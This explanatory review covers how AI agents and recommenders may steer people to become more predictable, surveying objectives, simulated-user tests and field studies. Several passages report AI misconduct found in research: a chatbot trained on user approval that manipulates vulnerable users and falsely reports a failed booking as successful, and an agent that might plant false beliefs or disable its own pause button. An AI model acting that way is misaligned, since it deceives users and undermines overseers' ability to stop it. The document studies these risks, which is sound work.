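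Suppose a video feed's designers treat Ines's interests as the delicate part of the state. One video earns 3 points now and makes her so keen on its topic that later videos earn 20. Another earns 4 now and leaves her interests on their default course, so later videos earn 10. An ordinary long-horizon feed picks the first video because its total is 23 rather than 14. The path-specific objective scores later videos as if her interests had followed their default course, so the totals are 13 and 14, and the feed picks the second.

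Now suppose the first video earns 5 points immediately because she likes it best. Its total becomes 15, the feed shows it, and her interests narrow anyway. The objective does not penalize side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it.

Their experiment does not meet that condition. They used an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But the drift continued, and even a random recommender caused some. An accurate recommender often shows users the same topics, which is enough to increase their interest in those topics.

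The method also needs a good world model of the person. Beyond a single step, no experiment can identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because nobody can observe the same evening with the assistant's effect on Ines removed and its other effects left in place. The designer has to simulate that evening. A poor simulation makes the agent's choices worse, but it doesn't restore the incentive as long as the simulated course of Z doesn't depend on the agent's action.

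In the case of Ines's sleep, this objective is at first no better than the preference-shift penalty. The assistant values an early night at 2, because that is how she would value it by default, so it has no reason to mention the headaches. But if she reads about sleep elsewhere and changes her mind, the assistant adapts at once, because the default course now starts from her new preferences. Under the penalty, her initial preferences would still count against the early night.

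That flexibility also lets an agent benefit from harm it caused by accident. In a version of the ice-cream problem where the agent sometimes acts at random, it occasionally pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path. An assistant that had accidentally given Ines a gambling habit could exploit the habit in the same way. And a tutor would have no reason to teach if its designer marked the pupil's knowledge as delicate, so a designer should mark only the parts of a person that the agent should not try to improve.

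### Rewarding people's power to reach varied goals

The objectives so far restrict what an agent gains from changing people. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give it something to pursue instead. Their agent does not try to learn what a person wants. It considers many goals that she might have, and estimates for each the probability V(g) that she would reach goal g if she tried. Her power, in bits, is

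W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

with the sum running over all the possible goals. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and they set it to 2 in their experiment, which makes reliable options worth more than unreliable ones. Two certain options give 1 bit, whereas four options that each succeed half the time give none.

Suppose Ines might want dinner out, a concert, a swim or a climb, and could manage each nine times in ten. Her power is log₂(4 × 0.9²), or 1.7 bits. If the assistant fills her week with standing dinners, she can always have dinner but manages each of the others only one time in five. Her power falls to 0.16 bits. Her evenings are now easy to predict, but the assistant scores much worse, which is the reverse of what happened under a penalty on total uncertainty.

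The agent does gain if the person becomes less erratic in pursuing a goal, since she is then more likely to reach it. This reward for predictability is more acceptable because it favours her reliably doing what she sets out to do, without requiring her to always pursue the same goal.

With several people, the agent's reward at each moment is −(Σ X⁻ξ)^η, summing over people, with X = 2^W for each person. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, so that no gain for someone whose W is already at least one bit can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options.

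In simple worked examples, such an agent would limit the number of options it offers. The best number is about (eᵝ − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what serves her goal. With ζ at 2, that is about 6 options when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3. The agent would also ask for confirmation before acting on an order, and in one example where people err 10% of the time, it would ask twice. In a small simulated world, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could get through, without any information about where the person wanted to go. It did so in all five training runs, though the world contained only one simulated person and a handful of cells.

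Some other results are less welcome. The agent might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs lead them to cooperate better and so reach more of their goals. It might also disable its own pause button if it considers itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty on the gap between what people expect of each other and what they actually do, which would discourage the agent from creating such false beliefs.

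The feed is a harder case for this objective because W counts the goals Ines could reach, not the ones she has, so it need not fall when her interests narrow. If she can still search for every topic but no longer wants to, her measured power is unchanged. The objective also works poorly for people who want fewer options. Ines may ask the assistant to lock her shopping app after midnight, which removes something she could do tonight. Even if she has clearly explained that she wants the lock, the assistant will agree only if its world model predicts that late purchases would reduce her power later by more than the lock reduces it now.

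## Testing an agent on simulated people

A formula can show that an agent would gain by steering people, but not whether the agent will learn to do so in training. Designers can test this with simulated people before the agent interacts with real ones.

### Krueger's tests for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied programs that change the data they later receive, as a recommender does when it changes its users' interests. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the program's score. A present incentive is *revealed* if the program would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. A program may fail to act on a revealed incentive because the task is too hard, so they built two tests simple enough to rule out that explanation.

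In the first, a program forecasts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so forecasting zero for both gives the lowest expected squared error on that step. But whenever the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes zero on the next step. If both normally have a variance of 1, always forecasting zeros gives an average squared error of 2.00 per step, while forecasting just over 0.5 for one number at every step gives about 1.25. The program therefore makes a slightly worse forecast now to make the world more predictable later.

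In the second test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move, but it reduces the reward on the next move by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per move, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only the current move's reward, which means defecting. If it mostly cooperates, it has learned to act on a future benefit that its designer meant to exclude.

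Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but large populations often failed, especially when the replacements were frequent.

Part of the reason is that selection can compare copies over a longer period than any copy's horizon. But population-based training failed even when it compared copies on the reward from a single step, because a copy that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and so is already getting the benefit. A copy that switches to defecting gains half a point once and then earns less than the cooperators.

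Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed for a similar reason without any selection. In 10 of 30 runs, it kept cooperating most of the time, but only when the researchers fixed the starting state and planted a first memory. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. Still, a designer can't assume that a discount factor of zero makes an agent short-sighted.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacements at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

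Their third experiment simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly all of the audience. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift. Farquhar and colleagues later ran the same simulation 100 times and found that context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end, because it also made the recommender more accurate.

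The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. A weak agent can therefore pass a test that a stronger agent with the same objective would fail. Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated users' interests to shift, so their result shows that a training method can increase the shift but doesn't measure how much real users change.

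### Later tests with language models

In a more realistic test, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot, on approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.

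In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their descriptions and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the problem. Adding safety training or filtering the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

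Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic for most people. They argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority, which seems right given the result with 2%. Designers testing an assistant should therefore look at each simulated person separately. If steering lowers the entropy of 2% of users by 0.71 bits, the average over all users falls by only 0.014 bits.

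### A proposed comparison of four agents

This test is a proposal built from these studies, and no published study appears to have run it in full. Gao and colleagues came closest when they tested video recommenders on simulated users, but those users' tastes could not change. The SILI experiments compared a stability bonus with an informed agent, and the preference-shift experiment tested a remedy, but neither included an uncertainty penalty.

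The test compares four versions of the assistant. One maximises only task reward. Each of the others adds a penalty on epistemic uncertainty, a penalty on total uncertainty, or a bonus when Ines behaves unsurprisingly. Every evening, each version chooses one of four actions.

It can *proceed* with a plan that Ines carries out half the time, for a reward of 2 if she does and 0 if she doesn't.

For a penalty of 0.03, the agent can first *ask* her how often she carries out such plans, and then proceed. Her answer gives it as much information as 96 evenings of data, but she hasn't decided about tonight, so the outcome varies as much as before.

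It can *hand over* the evening to her and receive a fixed 0.60, whatever she does.

It can *steer*, which takes a penalty of 0.10 and makes her carry out the plan 95% of the time. The rewards are then 1.1 if she does and −0.9 if she doesn't.

Before costs, every action has an expected task reward of 1.00, if handing over counts as a cost of 0.40, so the task gives the agent no reason to steer. Without the cost of steering, even the epistemic agent would steer, because its penalty slightly favours predictable behaviour.

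The table is based on the assumptions that both penalties subtract half a standard deviation and that the bonus agent loses half a point per bit of entropy. The log contains 1,000 steered evenings, and the table gives the number of unassisted evenings.

| Agent | Proceed | Ask | Hand over | Steer | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Proceed |
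| Epistemic penalty, 4 unassisted evenings | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.89 | Ask |
| Epistemic penalty, 1,000 unassisted evenings | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.89 | Proceed |
| Total-uncertainty penalty, 1,000 unassisted evenings | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.68 | Steer |
| Surprise bonus, 1,000 unassisted evenings | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.76 | Steer |

The epistemic agent asks when it has little data and proceeds when it has plenty. If it could not ask, it would steer until the log contained about 22 unassisted evenings, as in the earlier nudge example.

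The agent with the total-uncertainty penalty steers partly because handing the decision to Ines deducts 0.40 from its score. If the deduction were less than about 0.32, the agent would hand over. A designer may therefore be able to stop some steering by reducing this deduction. This works only if the uncertainty penalty applies to the agent's reward. If it applies to the predicted spread of Ines's behaviour, handing over does not avoid it, because she is still unpredictable when she plans her own evening.

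### Changing one factor at a time

The first factor, the amount of data on varied behaviour, changes only the epistemic agent's choice. The next table starts from the version with 1,000 unassisted evenings and makes one further change per row.

| Change | Task reward only | Epistemic penalty | Total-uncertainty penalty | Surprise bonus | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets Ines's true odds instead of a learned model | Proceed | Proceed | Steer | Steer | Knowing the odds removes epistemic uncertainty but leaves her choices as varied |
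| Steering has no effect on her | Proceed | Proceed | Hand over | Proceed | Handing over fixes the reward, but her behaviour is still surprising |
| An equally random machine replaces her | Proceed | Proceed | Steer | Steer | None of the four objectives refers to people |
| A single payment of 1 point makes her regular for good | Proceed | Proceed, unless the horizon exceeds about 110 evenings | Steer if the horizon is at least 6 evenings | Steer if the horizon is at least 3 evenings | Over a longer horizon, the gain from each evening adds up |

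Running the task-only agent once with the learned model and once with the true odds helps to detect model exploitation. If the agent steers only when it has the learned model, that model probably overestimated the reward from steering.

The row in which *steering has no effect* distinguishes an agent that changes a person from one that avoids her. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a content-selecting algorithm has no incentive to control users' opinions if it can't influence them. An agent that still gives up reward to steer in this row has either learned an inaccurate model or formed a habit of steering that doesn't help it.

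The *machine* could be a lift that breaks down half the time and that the assistant can pay someone to service. Each of the four agents should treat the lift and Ines alike. A designer testing a remedy, such as the preference-shift penalty, would instead hope for an agent that has the lift serviced and leaves Ines alone.

The clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues showed that the shortest *horizon* is not always the safest, so the designer should try several. They could also test an agent trained with the method in *MONA* (2025). That agent maximises only its immediate reward, but the reward includes an overseer's far-sighted approval.

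The bonus agent is also a check on the test. Its objective is designed to favour steering, so if it doesn't steer, either the agent is too weak or the simulation is faulty, and the other agents' good behaviour means little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a similar check. Before measuring whom a model tries to please, the researchers instructed versions of it to favour one party and confirmed that their method detected this.

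Two other versions of the test are worth running. In one, the designer trains many copies of each agent and keeps the best scorer, because selection revealed the incentive in Krueger's tests. In the other, the designer removes the action labelled "steer", so the agent can influence Ines only through ordinary suggestions and reminders. Hong and colleagues found that an agent could combine such familiar steps to gain influence, so an agent that ignores the labelled action may still steer her.

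The designer should also write down the predictions before running the test. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) varied the instructions, the incentive and the difficulty across six settings, and registered its predictions for the sixth before running it.

### Measuring how regular a person becomes

When there is no labelled steering action to count, the designer has to measure what Ines does. For a context c, such as a dry Tuesday, the measure is

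H(A | c) = −Σₐ p(a | c) log₂ p(a | c),

where A is her action and p(a | c) is how often she takes action a in that context. The designer calculates it at the no-agent baseline, calculates it again with the agent, and takes the difference. If she goes out half the time at baseline and 95% of the time with the agent, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29.

A simulation makes the baseline easy to obtain, because the designer can run the same Ines through the same weather and invitations with and without the agent, which nobody can do with a real person.

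Measuring entropy separately in each context can reveal a drop that pooling the contexts would hide. Suppose that at baseline Ines goes out half the time in any weather, and with the agent she goes out on 95% of dry evenings and 5% of wet ones. If dry and wet evenings are equally common, she still goes out half the time overall, so the entropy for all evenings together stays at 1 bit, but within each kind of weather it falls to 0.29 bits.

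The context must be something the agent can't change. If the designer treats "has a booking" as a context, an assistant that fills a simulated person's week with bookings may seem to have no effect, since she behaves the same as before whenever she has one. Weekday and weather are safer choices. The measure should also include the evenings that the agent hands over, because otherwise an agent that only avoids her less predictable evenings will seem to have made her more regular.

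Entropy does not depend on which option someone prefers. If Ines goes from staying in 95% of the time to going out 95% of the time, her entropy is unchanged even though her life is very different. The designer should therefore report the probabilities as well.

### How much data the measure needs

Entropy estimates from small samples are too low on average. If Ines really goes out half the time, her true entropy is 1 bit, but the average estimate is 0.78 from four evenings and 0.92 from ten. If the designer has hundreds of baseline evenings in some context but only four with the agent, the comparison will show an average fall of about 0.22 bits even if the agent did nothing. The error grows with the number of options. For eight equally likely activities and 20 evenings, it is about a quarter of a bit.

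Using the same number of evenings in both conditions cancels most of this error when the agent has no effect. The designer can also shuffle the evenings between the two conditions many times and see how large a difference chance alone produces.

The number of evenings needed depends on the size of the shift. About twenty evenings per condition are enough to detect a change from 50% to 95% most of the time. A change from 50% to 60% lowers the entropy by only 0.03 bits. The designer would need nearly 400 evenings per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change in the probability itself.

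More evenings can't make up for too few training runs, because the same algorithm may learn to steer in one run and not in another. Q-learning failed Krueger's test in a third of runs. If an assistant learns to steer in the same share of runs, a designer has a 13% chance of seeing no steering in five runs, and a chance below 2% in ten.

### When steering also helps with the task

The comparison depends on matching the task rewards. If steering also raised Ines's average enjoyment by more than 0.10, all four agents would steer, and the designer would learn nothing about the penalties. Rewards that match at the start may later differ, for example if she comes to enjoy her new routine, so the designer should measure each action's true average reward again after training.

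If the rewards don't match, the designer can vary the weight of the penalty. If the agent steers just as much with the weight at zero, the task reward is the more likely cause. The designer can also compare the agent with an informed one, as in the SILI experiments.

### When simulated people respond unrealistically

In a scripted simulation, the designer decides how easily people give in. The agent with the total-uncertainty penalty steers only if steering gets Ines to carry out the plan more than 90% of the time, and the bonus agent steers only if that rate is above about 76%. A designer who sets the rate at 95% has therefore already determined both results. Testing a range of rates shows how responsive people would have to be for each agent to steer, and the designer can later compare those thresholds with evidence about real people.

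Designers increasingly use language models to play the users instead. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

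These two faults can push the result of a steering test in opposite directions. A simulated Ines who cooperates too readily makes steering look more effective than it is. One who is too uniform can make it look less effective, because she leaves little variety for the agent to remove. If she goes out 95% of the time at baseline, no agent can lower her entropy by more than 0.29 bits.

*PRISM-X* (2026) also found that simulated users were more sycophantic and more homogeneous than real ones, and *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that prompted models follow rigid, stereotyped paths, while real people vary. But these errors are too inconsistent to correct with one adjustment. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated an agent's success with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones.

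Better instructions may not help much. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt using their findings, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reports more success with training a model to describe individual users. That model preserved more of the variety among real people.

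A designer can at least check that simulated users follow their instructions. *AcCoRD* (2026) runs eight tests on what its simulated users write, including whether they respond to the assistant's last message. For the four-agent test, the most important check is whether the simulated Ines goes out as often as intended when no agent is present. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with real people and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order.

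### When simulated people change between conditions

Even a simulated person who seems realistic may not be the same person in both conditions of an experiment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes two health coaches who each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach uses technical language about exercise, so the language model simulating the man may play a serious athlete. The other coach speaks in general terms, and the model may play someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, it may be only because he is easier to please.

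This happens because a language model fills in whatever its instructions leave out, using everything in the conversation so far. The coach's words can therefore affect traits that a real man would have had before meeting the coach. A randomised trial with real people avoids this problem because the treatment can't change who they were beforehand.

Lin and colleagues detect this drift by asking the simulated users about traits that the treatment should not affect, such as race or citizenship. They compare the answers across conditions using total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the difference between the shares of "yes" answers in the two conditions.

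Lin and colleagues tested six language models on opinion surveys that put a leading statement before the question, and on conversations with an agent that praised or criticised a book or film. For most models, they used 100 personas specifying only age and sex, and ran 30 trials per persona in each condition. In most cases, the answers about fixed traits differed substantially between conditions. The differences were smallest in the film conversations with the two weakest models, which they expected to be worst at inferring a character from context.

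To reduce the drift, the researchers asked the simulated users for more details, added these to the persona in both conditions, and ran the experiment again. In the surveys, general facts such as income and education at first increased the drift for several models, while details closely related to the question reduced it. In the conversations, the procedure helped many models but barely helped GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effect also changed over the first few rounds before levelling off, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates.

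The four-agent test can have the same problem. If an assistant sends firm reminders, the language model may infer that Ines likes a routine and simulate her that way. Her entropy would then be lower than at baseline even though the assistant had not changed anyone. To check for this, the designer could ask her in both conditions whether she kept to a routine before she had an assistant. If her answers differ, the model is simulating different people in the two conditions. Lin and colleagues warn that a question so closely related to the treatment may also pick up the treatment's real effects, so the designer should also ask more neutral questions.

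Small samples exaggerate drift. For a trait that half of the simulated users have, 30 answers per condition give an average distance of 0.10 between conditions even if there is no drift, and five answers give 0.25. Shuffling the answers between conditions shows how much of the measured distance is due to chance.

A designer can avoid most of this problem by writing Ines's baseline odds and her response to steering in ordinary code, and using the language model only to put her decisions into words. Her traits then can't drift in ways that affect what she does, but the realism of her choices depends entirely on that code.

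## Measuring changes in the variability of real people

The best-known claim that deployed systems already make people more predictable comes from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that social media algorithms that maximise clicks do so by working to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than by showing each user what she already likes. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

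The claim has four parts: users' preferences change, the recommender causes the change, the change makes users more predictable, and the change happens because the algorithm's objective rewards it. A study can support one of these without bearing on the others.

### What field studies have found

The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* grants that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but argues that current ones probably don't. It argues that any gain from reshaping people would probably be swamped by noise and by the gain from showing them what they already like. It also distinguishes a change in preferences from a change in information. If a feed introduces Ines to a climbing channel, she may predictably watch its later videos, but she may always have been someone who would enjoy them.

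Evidence on whether recommenders narrow people's interests is mixed, as Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) point out in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, and almost every paper seems to define the problem differently. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) list field studies in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, some in which recommendations broadened what individuals consumed and others in which they narrowed it. On politics, they cite a 2023 experiment that found no short-term effect on attitudes, and a 2020 study that followed chains of recommendations and found increased exposure to extreme content. Following such chains is useful for auditing what a recommender offers, but establishing that the recommender changed what anyone wanted requires a comparison group.

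The most informative recent experiment, in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), tested bedtime reminders on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips reminding viewers to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, and the researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 users outside it.

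About 18% of the treated users received a clip, against 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the treated group as a whole used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, its night use was still 3.6% higher, although the difference in total use had disappeared after about six weeks. Luo and colleagues estimate that night use rose by 93% among people who saw a clip only because of the campaign. That percentage is probably too high, because it is their increase divided by the average night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign.

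Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity material than they would have liked, so it had little data on their interest. The clips provided that data, and the recommender changed their feeds in response. The share of gaming videos in the treated group's feeds rose by 3.9% of its previous level, and the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. Both changes lasted for the next eight weeks. Categories that fans of celebrity videos already watched tended to gain most. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change.

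The researchers could not observe the recommender's updates directly. They also found that people became more likely to watch what it recommended in almost every category, including those with little connection to celebrities. They attribute this to better video choices within each category, but can't rule out that the clips made people fonder of the platform.

This is strong evidence that a recommender can cause lasting changes in what people do. It is much weaker evidence that their preferences changed, because the researchers themselves say the recommender discovered interests that people already had. They did not measure predictability. Their figures for 38 categories imply that the entropy of the average feed changed by well under 0.01 bits, out of nearly 5, so the average feed did not become noticeably narrower across those categories, though individual feeds may have.

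The experiment also can't establish whether the recommender's objective was the reason, because every user's recommender had the same one. It ranked videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares. Carroll and colleagues argue that training over a long horizon gives a recommender a direct incentive to make users easier to satisfy, but they demonstrated the resulting behaviour only on simulated users. The evidence that recommenders affect behaviour is therefore good, the evidence that they change tastes is mixed, and there is almost no direct evidence from real people for the last two parts of Russell's claim.

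### Variety within a person and between people

Suppose Ines and her neighbour Tomas each divide their free evenings equally between climbing and the cinema, in no particular order. A year later, Ines only climbs and Tomas only goes to the cinema. The entropy of each person's evenings has fallen from 1 bit to 0, and an assistant that has learned their habits can predict every evening. But half of all their evenings still go to each activity, so the entropy of their pooled evenings is still 1 bit, and a company that monitored only the totals would see no change.

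The two kinds of variety add up to the total:

H(A) = H(A | person) + I(A; person).

Here H(A) is the entropy of everyone's actions pooled, and H(A | person) is the entropy of each person's own actions, averaged over people. The last term, the mutual information, is how much learning who took an action reduces an observer's uncertainty about it. It measures how much people differ from one another.

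| How Ines and Tomas spend their evenings | Within-person | Between-person | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both divide them equally | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She only climbs, he only goes to the cinema | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both only climb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variability can also rise within each person while falling between people. If Ines had always climbed and Tomas had always gone to the cinema, a shared assistant that suggested both activities to both of them might make each life more varied and the two lives more alike. Someone worried about steering would welcome the higher within-person entropy, but someone worried about culture might regret that people differed less.

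Russell's claim is mainly about how much each person's behavior varies, because a recommender can identify the user whose feed it is filling. Differences between people matter more for its predictions when a user is new, since a newcomer is easier to predict if everybody is alike. A researcher therefore has to follow the same people over time and also compare them with one another. As in the simulated test, the researcher should make both measurements separately for contexts that the agent can't change, such as weekdays.

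### Writing with one assistant or two

In an experiment reported in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. Some had no help, some had one AI assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and some had both, with different roles. For a creative essay, for example, one assistant focused on imagination and the other on structure. The researchers recruited 419 people and analysed the 247 who passed an attention check and wrote at least 40 words for each essay.

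A language model extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers measured how similar the points were across people who had answered the same prompt. Average similarity was 0.735 without help, 0.748 with one assistant (p = 0.033 compared with no help) and 0.737 with two (p = 0.065 compared with one). On a five-point quality scale, essays written with one assistant scored 0.33 points higher than those written without help, and essays written with two scored 0.23 points higher.

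The narrowing is small, and the evidence for it is fragile. The researchers corrected for three comparisons when they tested essay quality, and the same correction would raise the narrowing's p-value from 0.033 to about 0.10. The direction agrees with earlier studies they cite. The apparent benefit of a second assistant is harder to interpret, because that group had an extra model and specialised roles, and either could have helped. Each person wrote only one essay of each kind, so the experiment measured differences between people but not variety within one person's writing.

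### Choosing after an AI has made a prediction

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people, based on a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem. In the main task, a participant could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. Participants were told that the second held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both, but no AI actually made predictions. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

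In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel filled the box. In the second, with 601 people, the shares were about 44% and 15%. Across both studies, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. In a third study, 303 people imagined themselves in situations such as a job interview. They made the equivalent choice in 27% of cases after an AI's prediction, 37% after a human expert's and 11% with no prediction.

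"Narrow" in the title refers to participants' reasoning, which Naito and Shirado inferred from their choices and explanations. The choices became more varied across people. In the second study, the entropy of choices rose from about 0.62 bits with the random device to 0.99 with the AI, because the group went from mostly taking both boxes to an almost even split. Believing that an AI can predict people can therefore change what they do without making them more alike.

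In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. The AI always predicted one box for about half of them and two boxes for the others. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but much of it seems to have a simpler explanation. Accuracy rose in the group where the AI always predicted two boxes. The second box was always empty for that group, so people had an ordinary reason to start taking both.

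Either way, a rise in accuracy does not by itself show that a forecaster is steering people or learning. This forecaster had no objective and learned nothing, but its accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points because people adapted to their situation.

### Agreeing on a description in a mixed group

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 players repeatedly described the same abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired them at random, and each partner wrote a sentence without seeing the other's. The more similar the two sentences were, the more the human players earned. Some players were AI agents, and people knew only that agents might be present. The table covers the 79 of the study's 127 people who took part in the main comparison. Similarity is the average over all pairs of players in the last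 round.

| Share of AI agents | Human players | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, a moderate number got in the way, and a large majority restored agreement, but on the agents' descriptions. The players settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit" when there were few agents, and on "triangle" and "square" when there were many. People in the group with 75% agents also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with 12.5%.

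Judging by the numbers of players, the study seems to have had only one group for each share of agents. The researchers report very small p-values, but players in a group influence one another, so 24 players are not 24 independent observations. Another group with the same mix might have settled on something different. The similarity scores also include pairs of agents, which wrote alike from the start. With 18 agents among 24 players, 55% of the pairs contain no human, so a score of 0.73 may be a poor measure of how far the six people converged.

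Chen and colleagues measured how steady each player was by comparing her descriptions from one round to the next. People became steadier in the second half of the game, and their steadiness increased more than the agents' did. But that figure combines all the conditions, and people settling on a shared word would become steadier even without agents. The game also rewarded everyone for being similar. The study is therefore useful evidence about whose convention a group adopts when its members want to agree, but not about whether people become more alike when nobody rewards them for it.

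### Narrowing without a reward for predictability

People may become more alike simply because they receive the same suggestions, or because they want others to understand them. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of both causes. It describes an author's style, p, by how often she uses each of a set of words and constructions. She has a preferred style, r, and a writing assistant has a style, q. After each use of the assistant, her style becomes

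(1 − α)p + α[(1 − λ)r + λq].

Here α is how quickly she adapts, and λ is how strongly she conforms to the assistant. Her style settles at (1 − λ)r + λq. If everyone conforms equally to one shared assistant, the difference between any two authors' styles shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. If λ is 0.6, 40% of the original difference remains.

Retraining the shared assistant on what people write changes the style that everyone is drawn towards, but in this case the differences between authors still shrink to 40%. Personalised assistants preserve more of these differences. If a share ρ of the writing that updates each assistant comes from its own user and the rest from the whole population, the fraction of the differences that remains is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). With λ at 0.6, this is 57% when ρ is 0.5 and 100% when ρ is 1. In simulations with 100 authors, average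 diversity was about three times as high with fully personalised updates as with no personalisation (0.171 against 0.057).

Thejaswi and colleagues then ask why authors would conform. Each author gains from being easy to read, weighted b, loses from departing from her preferred style, weighted c, and gains from being different from other authors, weighted θ. If the weights are the same for everyone and b is greater than θ, her best choice is

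λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c).

When b is 3 and c and θ are both 1, she chooses a λ of 2/3. This is higher than the group's best value of 1/2 because she ignores the benefit her distinctiveness gives to authors who want to stand out from her. Diversity measured by squared distance would be 2.25 times as high at 1/2 as at 2/3. These formulas assume that authors' departures from the shared style do not overlap. If nobody valued distinctiveness, θ would be zero and the individual and group choices would be the same, so standardisation is not always a loss in this model.

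The assistants in this model have no objective, so none of them is rewarded for predictability. If researchers find that people who use an assistant write more alike than people who don't, that alone is not evidence that the assistant had an incentive to make them less varied.

The model describes style rather than ideas, and its creators have not fitted it to real authors. It also gives every author a fixed preferred style, so it can't represent a person's range of styles narrowing, which is the change that matters most for steering. For example, a personalised assistant that keeps repeating Ines's habits back to her would preserve her difference from Tomas, but it might discourage her from ever writing differently.

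### When individual and collective diversity move apart

Simulations of shopping and music recommenders show why the choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of measure. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), recommendations made individual shoppers' purchases more varied but concentrated overall purchases on fewer products. Most of the increase in individual variety came from medium and heavy buyers.

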